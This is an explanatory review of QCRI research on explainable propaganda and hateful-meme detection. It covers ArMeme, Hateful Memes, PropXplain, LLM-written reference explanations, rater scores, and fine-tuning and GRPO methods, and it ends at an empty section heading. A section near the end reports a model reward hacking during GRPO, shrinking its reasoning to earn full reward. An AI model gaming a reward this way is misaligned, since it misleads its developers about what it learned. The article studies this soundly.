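# Firoj Alam and colleagues on explainable detection of propaganda and hateful memes

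## The detection task, the researchers and the labelled data

Propaganda detection and hate speech detection are tasks in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A system takes in a news paragraph, a post or a meme and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "propaganda" or "not hateful". An explainable system also returns a short written reason for the label. Firoj Alam and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) in Doha work on both tasks in Arabic and English, and since 2025 they have trained language models to produce the label and the reason together.

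### What counts as propaganda or hate

Propaganda, in this research, is content that tries to sway opinion through rhetorical or psychological techniques, such as loaded language or appeals to fear. Definitions vary with the material. For memes, Alam, Hasnat and colleagues (2024), in *ArMeme*, told their annotators to look for communication that deliberately misrepresents symbols or entities and appeals to emotion and prejudice, bypassing reason, to push an audience toward some goal. They added that memes are jokes and so lack rational argument. This makes annotation difficult, because annotators cannot use the absence of argument to tell a propagandistic meme from an ordinary one.

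The criterion is less strict for news text. *Can GPT-4 Identify Propaganda?* (Hasanain, Ahmed and Alam, 2024) uses "propaganda" and "persuasion" interchangeably. It counts a paragraph as propagandistic if it contains at least one propaganda technique, so an accurate paragraph with one emotive phrase qualifies.

The definition of hate comes from *The Hateful Memes Challenge* by Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), AI researchers at Facebook. The paper defines it as a direct or indirect attack on people based on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability. An attack means violent or dehumanizing speech, a statement of inferiority, or a call for exclusion or segregation, and mocking a hate crime also counts. Attacking a terrorist group is not hate speech under this definition, and neither is insulting a celebrity unless the insult is based on a protected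 characteristic.

Memes make both judgments harder because the meaning often depends on the picture and the words together. Kiela and colleagues illustrate this with the caption "love the way you smell today". The caption is friendly and a photograph of a skunk is harmless, but together they are an insult. With a photograph of roses, the same caption is a compliment. A program given only the caption or only the image cannot tell the insult from the compliment. The example is mean rather than hateful by the definition above, because Kiela and colleagues preferred not to print a real hateful meme.

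### The researchers and their institute

QCRI is a national research institute within Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU). Qatar Foundation, a private non-profit organisation, set it up in 2010, according to the online directory Populer's profile *Qatar Computing Research Institute*. Alam received a doctorate in computer science from the University of Trento in 2016, joined QCRI the same year and has been a Senior Scientist in its Social Computing division since 2024, according to HBKU's staff page *Dr. Firoj Alam*. The team list of QCRI's *TANBIH Project*, where Alam is principal investigator, includes Maram Hasanain, first author of the work on news text, as a postdoctoral researcher. Mohamed Bayan Kmainasi, first author of most of the recent work on memes, is a research assistant on the Critical Digital Literacy project, which runs from 2023 to 2028 with Alam as lead principal investigator,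 according to the HBKU research portal page *Mohamed Bayan Kmainasi*.

Most of the funding is Qatari public money. The acknowledgements for the meme datasets list a grant from the Qatar National Research Fund, part of the state's Research, Development and Innovation Council. According to QCRI's *Tanbih* page, an office for industry development and knowledge transfer gave the Tanbih platform a smaller sum, $82,000, partly for a manually annotated propaganda dataset.

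Much of this work began with Tanbih, a news aggregator meant to show readers the stance, bias and propaganda in what they read. Its earlier staff included Preslav Nakov, Alberto Barrón-Cedeño and Giovanni Da San Martino, whom QCRI's *Tanbih news project* lists as former colleagues. In 2019 Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues built a collection of news labelled as propaganda or not. The same year Da San Martino and colleagues drew up a list of 18 techniques and marked the exact stretches of English news text, called spans, where each occurred. Alam helped extend the approach to English memes in 2021 and to Arabic tweets in 2022. *Large Language Models for Propaganda Span Annotation* (2023) compared GPT-4's annotations with people's to test whether a large language model could mark the spans itself. In 2024 fourteen teams took part in a public competition, which Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues (2024)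 describe in *ArAIEval Shared Task*. Its tasks were to find the propaganda spans in Arabic tweets and news, and to separate propagandistic memes from the rest.

All of those systems returned only labels or spans. In 2025, MemeIntel added explanations for memes and PropXplain added them for news text. In August 2026, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) combined these kinds of annotation in *ProBel*, an Arabic and English resource where the same news sentence has a yes-or-no label, its techniques, the marked spans and an explanation. Da San Martino, now at the University of Padova, is a co-author.

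### Three sets of human labels

The explanations rest on labels that people had already assigned, and those labels are less solid in some places than in others.

**ArMeme** is the Arabic meme collection. Alam and colleagues picked public groups on Facebook and Instagram that discussed politics, celebrities and public figures, added images from Pinterest and from a keyword search on Twitter, and ended up with 129,498 images, more than four-fifths of them from Instagram. They then removed near-duplicates, threw out images in which software found no text, and ran a classifier to discard whatever did not look like a meme. The budget allowed for about 6,000 annotations, so they drew that many at random. Three native Arabic speakers looked at each image and chose one of four classes, with the majority deciding. The result is 5,725 images:

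| Class | Images | Of these, in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Not propaganda | 3,764 | 746 |
| Propaganda | 1,388 | 275 |
| Not a meme | 286 | 57 |
| Other | 287 | 56 |

The "Other" category holds memes with explicit nudity or swearing, memes in languages other than Arabic, and memes that the annotator could not understand because of the dialect or the tiny print.

Agreement among the annotators was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.528 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Alam and colleagues dropped about 200 memes on which the annotators disagreed, but many of the remaining labels were decided by a two-to-one vote. This matters because a model later has to write a confident justification for each of them.

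**Hateful Memes** is the English set, and its memes are deliberately artificial. Kiela and colleagues filtered more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States down to roughly 46,000 candidate memes. To solve the licensing problem, annotators then rebuilt memes from this pool on stock photographs from Getty Images, keeping the caption and looking for a picture that preserved the original meaning. A different group of annotators, trained for four hours in the definition of hate, rated each new meme as hateful, not hateful or unsure, and experts settled cases of serious disagreement.

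In the last and most distinctive step, the annotators tried to make "benign confounders" for the hateful memes. These are copies with a minimal change to the image or the text that flips the label, as when roses replace the skunk. They are meant to prevent models from succeeding by relying on the text or the image alone, and they worked in 2020. On a test set split evenly between the two classes, a model that read only the text got 62.8% right, the better of the two image-only models got 52.7%, and the best combined model got 69.5%. Trained human annotators got 84.7%, so even people depart from the official label about one time in seven.

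The original release had exactly 10,000 memes. *MemeIntel* (Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with 11,040, of which 3,969 are hateful, because it replaces the original development and test sets with the "unseen" ones. Its test set has 2,000 memes, 750 of them hateful.

**ArPro** covers Arabic news. Hasanain and colleagues gathered articles from pages linked to claims that fact-checkers had examined, on the theory that controversial claims attract propaganda, and from an in-house archive of 600,000 articles from more than 400 news sites. They took 8,000 paragraphs from these articles. Three annotators read each paragraph and highlighted every span that used one of 23 techniques, which fall into six broad categories. Spans could overlap, so a single phrase might count as both name-calling and a smear.

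The annotators worked separately and agreed rather little. Alpha was 0.243 for the choice of techniques and only 0.296 for the simpler question of whether a paragraph contained any technique. Two annotators with more experience then went through each paragraph together, resolved the conflicts and added what the first three had missed. The individual annotators' agreement with these final labels averaged 0.622 on the yes-or-no question, but this does not measure independent agreement, because the reviewers could see the annotators' work when they decided.

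The techniques are also very unevenly distributed. Loaded language accounts for 10,388 of the 17,521 marked spans, or 59%, while the straw man (misrepresenting an opponent's view) appears 25 times and whataboutism 28 times. Of the 8,000 paragraphs, 5,034, or about 63%, count as propagandistic. Given the low bar described above, that figure reflects how common emotive wording is in the news more than how much of the news is propaganda in the everyday sense.

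### Methods and measures

A language model learns from large amounts of text to continue or answer a piece of text. A vision-language model also accepts images, so it can be given a whole meme. Either can be used "zero-shot", with instructions but no examples, or after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task.

Accuracy, the share of items that a model labels correctly, can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. In the ArMeme test set, 746 of the 1,134 images are labelled "not propaganda", so a program that always gave that answer would score 65.8%.

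Macro-F1 exposes the trick. It begins with two numbers for each class. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of the items truly in that class that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that labels every item "not propaganda" has a precision of 0.658 and a recall of 1 for that class, which gives an F1 of 0.794. It never uses the other three labels, so each of those scores 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the four classes, which here is 0.794 / 4, or about 0.20. On the Hateful Memes test set, always choosing the most common label gives 62.5% accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 0.38. These scores are the baselines for any later result.

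Accuracy and macro-F1 can rank models differently. In the experiments of Alam and colleagues on ArMeme, a multilingual text model called mBERT had the highest accuracy, 70.7%, with a macro-F1 of 0.487. Qarib, a model trained on Arabic tweets, was one point lower in accuracy but had a higher macro-F1, 0.551.

Macro-F1, though, gives the 113 test images in the two small classes as much weight as the 1,021 in the two large ones. Given only the image, GPT-4o scored 0.305 on the four-class test. It scored 0.810 on a related set of 607 memes with only the two propaganda classes. The two sets also differ in other ways, but much of ArMeme's apparent difficulty probably comes from "other" and "not a meme", categories that have little to do with propaganda.

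Explanations need a different kind of score because there is no single right wording. The group uses two automatic measures that compare a generated text with a reference text. METEOR matches words, allowing for variants such as different endings. BERTScore compares the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words in context, so a paraphrase can still score well. Because both measure closeness to the reference, a sound explanation that picks out a different feature of the meme may score badly on either.

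### Hate in Arabic memes, and the missing reasons

With these datasets alone, the group could study propaganda only in Arabic memes and hate only in English ones, so any difference between the two tasks could also be due to the language. Alam, Biswas and colleagues first tried to connect propaganda and hate at a conference in December 2024. In *Propaganda to Hate* (2025), they added hate labels to an Arabic propaganda meme dataset of about 3,100 items, analysed it with several language models working as agents, and found an association between propaganda and hate.

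A purpose-built set followed in July 2026, described in *AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026). Three native speakers labelled 5,000 Arabic memes as hateful or not, and recorded the kind of attack in the hateful ones, from mockery (1,007 memes) to calls for exclusion (17). The set contains 1,850 hateful memes (37%). Agreement on whether a meme was hateful was far higher than agreement in the propaganda sets, at 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure. The 37% share does not estimate how common hate is, because a language model, Gemma-3-12B, had pre-sorted 71,000 memes to raise the number of relevant cases. Hate that Gemma failed to recognise may be under-represented.

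The experiments on this set also show that fine-tuning still improves recent models. It raised the macro-F1 of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open vision-language model, from 0.643 zero-shot to 0.768. GPT-5 scored 0.628 zero-shot and found only 28% of the hateful memes.

None of these human-labelled datasets included explanations for the labels. ArMeme's annotators did not record why they labelled an image as propaganda. ArPro's labels identify each technique and where it occurs, but they don't cover how the phrase works on a reader. In the abstract of PropXplain on QCRI's publication list, Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues attribute the field's neglect of explanations largely to this shortage of data with both labels and explanations. Hee and colleagues had published explanations for hateful memes in 2023, but the MemeIntel team decided against using them because they found the wording unnatural and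 thought it took too little account of the images. Explanations were even scarcer in Arabic. Of the eight Arabic meme datasets that Kmainasi and colleagues compare in AHA-MEMES, only the group's own MemeXplain, built for MemeIntel, pairs its labels with explanations.

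## How the reference explanations are written and checked

The QCRI group had large commercial models write the missing reasons. In MemeIntel, Kmainasi and colleagues describe the procedure with two functions:

f(item, label) = explanation

g(item) = (label, explanation)

A strong model receives a meme and its human label and writes a short reason for that label. These reasons are the reference explanations. A smaller model trains on them to produce both the label and the reason from the meme alone, and researchers score its explanations by how closely they match the references. If the references have a systematic fault, the smaller model will learn it and score well for repeating it.

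Giving the model the human label makes sense because strong general models were poor at choosing the label themselves. In *PropXplain*, Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o label news text zero-shot, and it reached a macro-F1 of only 0.567 in Arabic and 0.630 in English. Without the human label, it would have written many explanations for the wrong answer. The drawback is that the model justifies the label it is given without ever having to check whether that label is right.

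### The prompts for memes

Kmainasi and colleagues used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to explain every item in ArMeme and Hateful Memes, and called the result MemeXplain. Each Arabic meme has an explanation in Arabic and another in English so that they could test whether small models could explain memes in both languages. Including those for the English memes, there are about 22,500 explanations. They set the limit at 100 words after trying several lengths. Earlier research had found that the shortest explanations often don't help readers and that people are less willing to read long ones. The Arabic explanations average 70 words, the English ones for the same memes 94, and those for Hateful Memes 85.

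The prompt for Arabic memes describes GPT-4o as an expert in detecting propaganda images and states that a human expert has already classified the image. GPT-4o must not change the label. It has to describe the objects, symbols and colours, paraphrase any text, and work out how the text and the picture together support "the known propaganda technique". It then explains in up to 100 words why these elements led the human to classify the image that way. The prompt for Hateful Memes lists much the same steps.

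GPT-4o had no way of knowing why the human expert chose a label. The datasets contain labels but no reasons for them, and for ArMeme the "human expert" was a majority of three annotators, who may have had different reasons for the same choice. The problem is clearest in the "other" category. An annotator could put a meme there because the print was too small to read or the dialect was unfamiliar, and GPT-4o could not tell from the image that this had happened. ArMeme doesn't record propaganda techniques either, so GPT-4o had to come up with the technique that was described in the prompt as "known".

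The printed prompts give the correct label at the start, but they always end with a request to explain why the human chose "propaganda" or "hateful". About 76% of the ArMeme images and 64% of the Hateful Memes have some other label, so if Kmainasi and colleagues used the wording as printed, most of their requests were contradictory. GPT-4o seems to have followed the label at least some of the time. In one example from the paper, the reference explanation for a meme labelled "not hateful" describes it as harmless wordplay on a nationality and a species, with no group as its target.

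### Explanations for news text

The explaining model had better evidence for news, because annotators had marked the propagandistic phrases and named the technique in each. Hasanain and colleagues used both, so the explanations at least start from words that people picked out. The model explained the individual spans as well as the whole text.

Hasanain and colleagues used OpenAI o1, which the MemeIntel team had wanted to try but could not access. In pilot studies, they compared samples from o1 and GPT-4o and judged o1's explanations better on average, though they give no figures for the comparison. Their prompt is much shorter than the one for memes and leaves out the human expert and the expert's motives. They ask for one explanation, under 100 words and very specific to the paragraph, of why the paragraph as a whole is or is not propagandistic. The explanations average 48 words in Arabic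 and 61 in English.

PropXplain has 21,097 Arabic items and 6,015 English ones. The Arabic items include ArPro's 8,000 paragraphs, about 7,000 more paragraphs, and about 5,700 tweets about the Israeli-Palestinian war from the second week of November 2023. The English items are single sentences from 250 articles, most of them about politics or the same war. In Arabic, 63.7% of the items are labelled propagandistic, compared with 27.2% in English, partly because a paragraph is more likely than a sentence to contain at least one propaganda technique.

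All 250 English articles supplied sentences for the training set, and 225 of them also supplied sentences for the test set. A model can therefore be tested on a sentence after training on explanations of other sentences from the same article.

Items labelled "not propagandistic" have no marked spans, so o1 had to explain why the text was not propaganda without any spans to point to. One such item is a remark by someone who had gone around asking for a half-billion-dollar bond. According to the reference explanation, it is not propagandistic because it merely conveys a person's experience. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that had not been trained for this task, labelled the remark propagandistic on the ground that a personal anecdote is probably meant to persuade. Both explanations read well and rest on the same feature of the text, and a reader who saw only one would probably accept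 it.

### What the raters judged

Both teams asked people to rate the explanations for the test sets. Each had six raters, all native Arabic speakers fluent in English with at least a bachelor's degree, and three of them scored each explanation. They saw the item, its label and the explanation, and gave from 1 to 5 points on four criteria:

- **Informativeness:** does the explanation give enough relevant detail to show why the item has this label?
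- **Clarity:** is it well written and easy to understand?
- **Plausibility:** does it logically support the label, and is it reasonable given the content?
- **Rated faithfulness:** does it accurately reflect the reasoning behind the label, without misleading or unrelated details?

These are the average scores:

| Explanations | Number rated | Informativeness | Clarity | Plausibility | Rated faithfulness |
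|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArMeme, in Arabic | 1,134 | 4.74 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 4.64 |
| ArMeme, in English | 200 | 4.13 | 4.50 | 3.81 | 3.91 |
| Hateful Memes | 2,000 | 4.10 | 4.18 | 4.04 | 4.01 |
| PropXplain, Arabic | 1,326 | 4.26 | 4.49 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
| PropXplain, English | 922 | 4.71 | 4.76 | 4.71 | 4.72 |

The number of explanations rated equals the size of each test set, except for the English explanations of ArMeme, where Kmainasi and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 to save money. Their limitations section describes the rated part of every set as a small sample, which doesn't fit their main account. By these counts, people rated about 15% of MemeXplain and 8% of PropXplain. No one rated the training explanations, although the same models wrote them in the same way.

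On this evidence, GPT-4o and o1 write clear explanations that usually fit the label they were given. The scores are much weaker evidence that the label was right. Kmainasi and colleagues told their raters that they did not have to agree or disagree with it. The guidelines printed in PropXplain lack that sentence, but they also have raters judge only whether the explanation supports the label shown. This sensibly separates the quality of the explanation from the quality of the label, but it also means that a skilful explanation of a wrong label can earn a 5.

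Faithfulness is the hardest of the four ratings to interpret. A 5 means that the explanation "fully and accurately reflects the correct reasoning", but the raters had no record of anyone's reasoning to compare it with. They could only judge what a sensible reason for the label would be, which is nearly the same as judging plausibility. The average scores for faithfulness and plausibility are within 0.10 of each other in every row of the table. One would expect this if the raters treated the two as the same thing, but confirming that would require the scores for individual items.

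The English explanations of Arabic memes scored lowest. Their plausibility score of 3.81 is just below a 4, which the guidelines define as an explanation that "logically supports the label and is mostly reasonable". GPT-4o also wrote the Arabic explanations, which scored 0.88 higher. Kmainasi and colleagues don't explain the gap, and they planned to have the rest of the test set rated. The gap matters because they trained their most accurate model for Arabic memes on the English explanations.

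In PropXplain, the English explanations scored higher than the Arabic ones on every criterion, so English can't be the whole problem. The mix of labels may play a part. About 72% of the English test sentences are not propagandistic, and it may be easier to satisfy a rater that a sentence isn't propaganda than to explain how a propagandistic one manipulates. Separate averages for the two labels would settle this, but Hasanain and colleagues don't report them.

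A bigger gap is that the scores have nothing to be compared with. Neither team included human-written explanations, or explanations arguing for the opposite label, among the explanations being scored. If annotators had labeled a meme hateful and GPT-4o's argument that it was not hateful scored 4.0, a 4.0 for an explanation of the official label would mean very little. Other researchers could run this check because Kmainasi and colleagues have put MemeXplain on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

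### How far the raters agreed

Both papers also report strong agreement among the raters. They measure it with an index that compares the spread of the scores for one explanation with the largest spread possible:

agreement = 1 − (observed variance / maximum variance)

The variance is largest when half the raters give 1 and the other half give 5. On this scale that is

0.5 × (5² + 1²) − (0.5 × (5 + 1))² = 13 − 9 = 4

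The index is 1 when all raters give the same score and 0 when they split evenly between the two ends of the scale. Its averages were above 0.83 for ArMeme and above 0.92 for Hateful Memes. In PropXplain, every average was at least 0.89 for Arabic and 0.94 for English.

These high values are easy to reach. If raters never read the explanations and tossed a coin between 4 and 5, the variance of their scores would be 0.25 and the index would be 1 − 0.25/4, or about 0.94. Raters who picked at random among 3, 4 and 5 would have a variance of about 0.67 and an index of 0.83. Even picking at random from the whole scale would give 0.5. A high value may therefore show only that everyone rated generously.

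For the same reason, the index can't be compared with the agreement on the labels themselves. Krippendorff's alpha was far lower for the labels of ArMeme and ArPro, but alpha corrects for chance and this index does not, so the gap doesn't show that people agree far more about the explanations than about the labels. Alpha has the opposite weakness. If nearly every explanation deserves a 4 or a 5, there is little difference between items for the raters to agree on, and alpha can be low even when their scores are close. It would help to know whether the raters marked down the same explanations, but neither paper reports this.

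### Larger sets with less checking

In January 2026, the group extended the method to far more data with *MemeLens* (Shahroor, Kmainasi and colleagues, 2026), which combines 38 public meme datasets. Their tasks range from hate and propaganda to metaphor and humour, and they cover nine languages: English, Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Spanish, Hindi, Romanian and Russian. GPT-4.1 wrote an English explanation for each of some 240,000 labelled items. There are fewer distinct memes than items, because one collection can supply several tasks. The non-English datasets also have explanations in their own language. The English explanations average 118 words and those in the other languages 104, excluding Chinese, in which words are hard to count.

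The new prompt is better than the one for MemeXplain in several ways. Instead of asking what led a human to the label, it states that GPT-4.1 is "NOT predicting the label" and must justify the one provided. It also defines the task and lists the possible labels. The explanation must cite at least two things visible in the image and one piece of the text, without inventing details. The version in the second language must make the same claims as the English one.

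These rules make an explanation easier to check against the meme. But the prompt also requires GPT-4.1 to describe how the image and text work together. Some memes are hateful only because of their caption, and for these the requirement pushes the model to find a role for the picture.

The humour task is the clearest sign that a fluent explanation can support an unreliable label. The model card for QCRI's *MemeLens-VLM* lists four labels for this task: "not-funny", "funny", "very-funny" and "hilarious". GPT-4.1 had to justify the label each meme already had, and these explanations are the longest in the collection, averaging 128 words. Yet the model that Shahroor and colleagues trained on the combined data scored a macro-F1 of 0.248 on the task, roughly what guessing would achieve. If the difference between "very funny" and "hilarious" is mostly the annotators' taste, there is little to explain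 about why a meme received one label rather than the other.

Shahroor and colleagues report no human ratings of their own. They rely on MemeIntel, citing it as evidence that GPT-4.1's explanations average above 4 on all four criteria. But the explanations rated in MemeIntel came from GPT-4o, and the English ones for Arabic memes fell below 4 on two of the criteria. Some human checking may be under way, as QCRI's *MemeLens Hateful EN Explanation HI* is an annotation page where people can verify explanations, but it gives no results.

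ProBel, from August 2026, returns to news and adds ArPro's 23 techniques and the marked spans to PropXplain's labels and explanations. Kmainasi and colleagues start with the spans and derive the rest from them. A sentence is propagandistic if it contains at least one marked span, which rules out contradictions such as a marked slur in a "not propagandistic" sentence. As in ArPro, a few techniques dominate, with the three most common occurring in 94.8% of the propagandistic Arabic items and 67.0% of the English ones.

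The Arabic texts are the same as in PropXplain, but the English part has grown from 6,015 sentences to 26,637. The paper gives the size of the English training set as 18,775 in one table and 20,077 in another, and only the second figure adds up to the stated total. It also isn't entirely clear where the new sentences came from. Kmainasi and colleagues added 97 articles, but these would explain the growth only if each supplied more than 200 sentences, and PropXplain took about 24 per article. Many of the new sentences probably come from the old articles.

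For the explanations, they kept using o1, a model from 2024, and gave it the label, the techniques and the spans. This keeps the old and new explanations comparable, but it means they did not use the better models released in the nearly two years since. To save money, they did not have the new English explanations rated, and they cite the PropXplain scores instead. The evidence for the quality of the roughly 20,600 new explanations is therefore the favorable ratings that three people each gave to a set of 922 earlier ones.

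## Training models to give a label and a reason

The QCRI group used the reference explanations to train small open models to produce both a label and an explanation. For PropXplain, Hasanain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (2024) with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small matrices added to them. The model reads a news text and writes a label, then an explanation.

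A language model writes from left to right, so a reason that comes after the label cannot change the label. Training the model to explain can therefore improve or worsen its labels only by changing weights that both tasks share.

For comparison, Hasanain and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of Llama on labels alone. That copy reached a macro-F1 of 0.780 in Arabic and 0.686 in English, while the copy that also explained its labels reached 0.760 and 0.675. The drop is small, and some of it may be chance, since the test sets are small and the paper reports no significance test. English accuracy rose from 76.6% to 78.1%, probably because the explaining model leaned a little further toward "not propagandistic", the more common label in English. Its explanations were also much closer to o1's than those of Llama without fine-tuning, with BERTScore rising from 0.507 to 0.706 in Arabic and from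 0.596 to 0.751 in English.

### Labels first, then explanations

At first, training on explanations as well as labels hurt classification much more for memes. In MemeIntel, Kmainasi and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 11B (2024), a vision-language model, on both together. On ArMeme it reached a macro-F1 of 0.257, not far above the 0.20 from labeling every meme "not propaganda".

Alam and colleagues blame a conflict between the two tasks. Choosing a label means assigning an image and its text to one of a few categories, while explaining means writing fluent prose, and the two can require different changes to the model's weights. The difference in length probably makes this worse. A label is a few tokens long (the word pieces a model reads and writes) and an explanation is nearly a hundred words, so most of the corrections the model gets in training concern wording.

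Their remedy is to train in two stages. Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. Here it has two parts:

L = L_classif + W · L_expl

In stage one, W is 0, so the model learns only to label. In stage two, W is 1, and the model learns to explain while continuing to train on the labels. On ArMeme, two-stage training gave 72.1% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.536, compared with 68.2% and 0.257 for one stage. On Hateful Memes, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 79.9%.

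The gain is almost entirely in the labels. On ArMeme, the BERTScore for explanations was 0.70 with either one or two training stages, and on Hateful Memes it was 0.777 against 0.767. Kmainasi and colleagues write that the score for Arabic explanations rose from 0.58 with one stage to 0.72 with two, but in their results table the 0.58 belongs to the untrained model, and the table has no one-stage result for Arabic explanations.

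It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the order of the stages, because the researchers report no one-stage model with the same total amount of training. The two-stage model had an extra round of training, and it improved further with a lower learning rate and more passes over the data in stage two.

Llama trained on labels alone got 68.0% on ArMeme (macro-F1 0.452) and 77.7% on Hateful Memes (0.748), worse than the two-stage model on both. Learning to explain may have improved the labels, but Kmainasi and colleagues warn against comparing these two sets of results because the models learned from different versions of the data. The extra training could account for the difference here too.

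### A warm-up with chains of thought

Neither Llama model reasons before it answers. In *Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes?* (2026), Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues switched to a model that does, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (2025). It outputs a private chain of thought, the label, and an explanation for the reader. Because the chain of thought comes first, it can influence the label. That paper covers only Hateful Memes. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues then revised the method and extended it to ArMeme.

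Prompting tests gave some reason to expect reasoning to help. Kmainasi and colleagues prompted nine models, without further training, both with and without a request to reason first. Reasoning raised the average macro-F1 by 0.022 on Hateful Memes and by 0.079 on the Arabic dataset ArMeme, where the gain started from a very low base. Without reasoning, Llama 3.2 11B labeled about 95% of the ArMeme images "not a meme" and got 7% right. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout did slightly worse on ArMeme when they reasoned.

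Training begins with a supervised warm-up, in which the model imitates worked examples. The examples contain labels, reference explanations and finer labels. For hateful memes, the finer labels are the group attacked and the kind of attack, both taken from existing annotations. ArMeme had no comparable annotations, so GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout each listed the propaganda techniques in every meme, and Gemini 3 Pro merged the lists. On about 150 memes that people also annotated, agreement between people and models was 0.77 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement.

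GPT-4.1 also wrote the chains of thought. It received the correct label and the finer labels, along with instructions to reason independently and not to copy the reference explanation. Like the reference explanations, these chains were written to justify an answer that was already given.

The table shows the results at each step and, for comparison, those of two plain classifiers, which are vision-language models fitted with an output layer that only picks a label.

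| Training | Hateful Memes: accuracy | Macro-F1 | ArMeme: accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up on labels and explanations | 77.0% | 0.75 | 64.2% | 0.43 |
| Warm-up with finer labels added | 78.1% | 0.77 | 69.3% | 0.51 |
| Warm-up with finer labels and chains of thought | 79.2% | 0.78 | 70.3% | 0.54 |
| GRPO without a warm-up | 76.8% | 0.75 | 70.9% | 0.332 |
| Full warm-up, then GRPO | 81.2% | 0.79 | 72.9% | 0.577 |
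| The same, with a reward for thinking length | 82.0% | 0.80 | 72.6% | 0.597 |
| The same, then majority-vote training | 81.8% | 0.79 | 72.8% | 0.612 |
| Plain classifier, Gemma 3 12B | 78.0% | 0.74 | 74.8% | 0.597 |
| Plain classifier, Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.0% | 0.77 | 76.6% | 0.594 |

Each addition to the warm-up improved the model's predicted labels. But at least on Hateful Memes, the model trained with chains of thought started from the finished model trained without them, so some of its gain may come from its three extra passes of training. On ArMeme, the advantage of the chains disappeared after reinforcement learning. A model whose warm-up had only labels and explanations then scored 0.579, and the model with finer labels and chains scored 0.577.

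### How GRPO scores an answer

After the warm-up comes GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each meme, the model writes 16 different answers, and a fixed formula gives each answer a reward R. The program then compares each answer with its group:

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. To keep the model from changing too fast, training also caps the size of each update and penalizes divergence from the warmed-up model.

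The reward adds up five parts. Format checks that the chain of thought, label and explanation are all in place. The label part is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The METEOR part is simply the explanation's METEOR score. The last two parts concern the length of the reasoning and of the explanation. Here is what three answers would earn if they had the right format and length and differed only in the label or the wording:

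| Part | Weight | Right label, METEOR 0.5 | Right label, METEOR 0.2 | Wrong label, METEOR 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.35 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Label | 0.35 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0 |
| METEOR | 0.12 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.060 |
| Thinking length | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Explanation length | 0.08 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.940 | 0.904 | 0.590 |

A wrong label costs 0.35. A fall in METEOR from 0.5 to 0.2, which is a large drop in similarity to the reference, costs 0.036. Even the word count can matter more. The explanation-length part is

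exp(−(L − 100)² / (2 × 20²))

where L is the number of words. A 60-word explanation earns about 0.14 on this part instead of 1, which costs 0.069 after weighting, nearly twice as much as the drop in METEOR.

The weights understate the influence of the explanation because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose a group had only two answers, with rewards of 0.940 and 0.590. Each would be one standard deviation from the average, so their advantages would be +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if the rewards were 0.940 and 0.904. On an easy meme where all 16 answers have the right label and format, only the wording and lengths determine the advantages.

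GRPO needs the warm-up. Without it, the ArMeme model reached a macro-F1 of only 0.332, although its accuracy of 70.9% looks respectable. Applied after the warm-up, GRPO improved the models on both datasets. Kmainasi and colleagues tested these gains by resampling the test memes, and all were statistically significant except the gain from 79.2% to 81.2% on Hateful Memes. Resampling doesn't measure variation between training runs, and each main result comes from a single run.

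### When the reasoning shrank

Reward hacking is when a model raises its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Kmainasi and colleagues saw a case of it in the first version of the method, whose reward had only four parts: format (0.5), label (0.4), explanation length (0.05) and METEOR (0.05). During training, the reward of the model that had learned from chains of thought went up while its answers became much shorter, because it was compressing its reasoning. The reward didn't discourage this, since a few words of reasoning could earn as much as a careful analysis if the label was right.

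The same thing happened on ArMeme, and Kmainasi and colleagues added the thinking-length part to stop it. Reasoning of at least 150 units earns the full amount (the paper doesn't specify words or tokens). Below that, with T as the length of the reasoning, the model earns

exp(−(T − 150)² / (2 × 50²))

so reasoning of length 50 earns about 0.14 and loses 0.086 of the total reward. There is no bonus for going beyond 150, which removes the incentive to ramble. The length of the reasoning then stabilised.

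It is less clear that longer reasoning improved the labels. On ArMeme, macro-F1 rose from 0.577 to 0.597, while accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.6%. On Hateful Memes, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 82.0%, or 16 more memes labeled correctly out of 2,000, but the thinking-length reward does not seem to be the only thing that changed. The later paper describes different reward weights and more passes over the data, yet all the earlier scores for that dataset are identical in both papers, so Kmainasi and colleagues probably carried the old results over.

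The model whose reasoning shrank was also the most accurate one in the first paper, so "hacking" may be a harsh word for what it did. If it could label memes just as well with little reasoning, much of the reasoning may have been unnecessary. The new reward can't show whether it was, because it measures only length and would score padding as highly as real reasoning.

### Learning from its own majority vote

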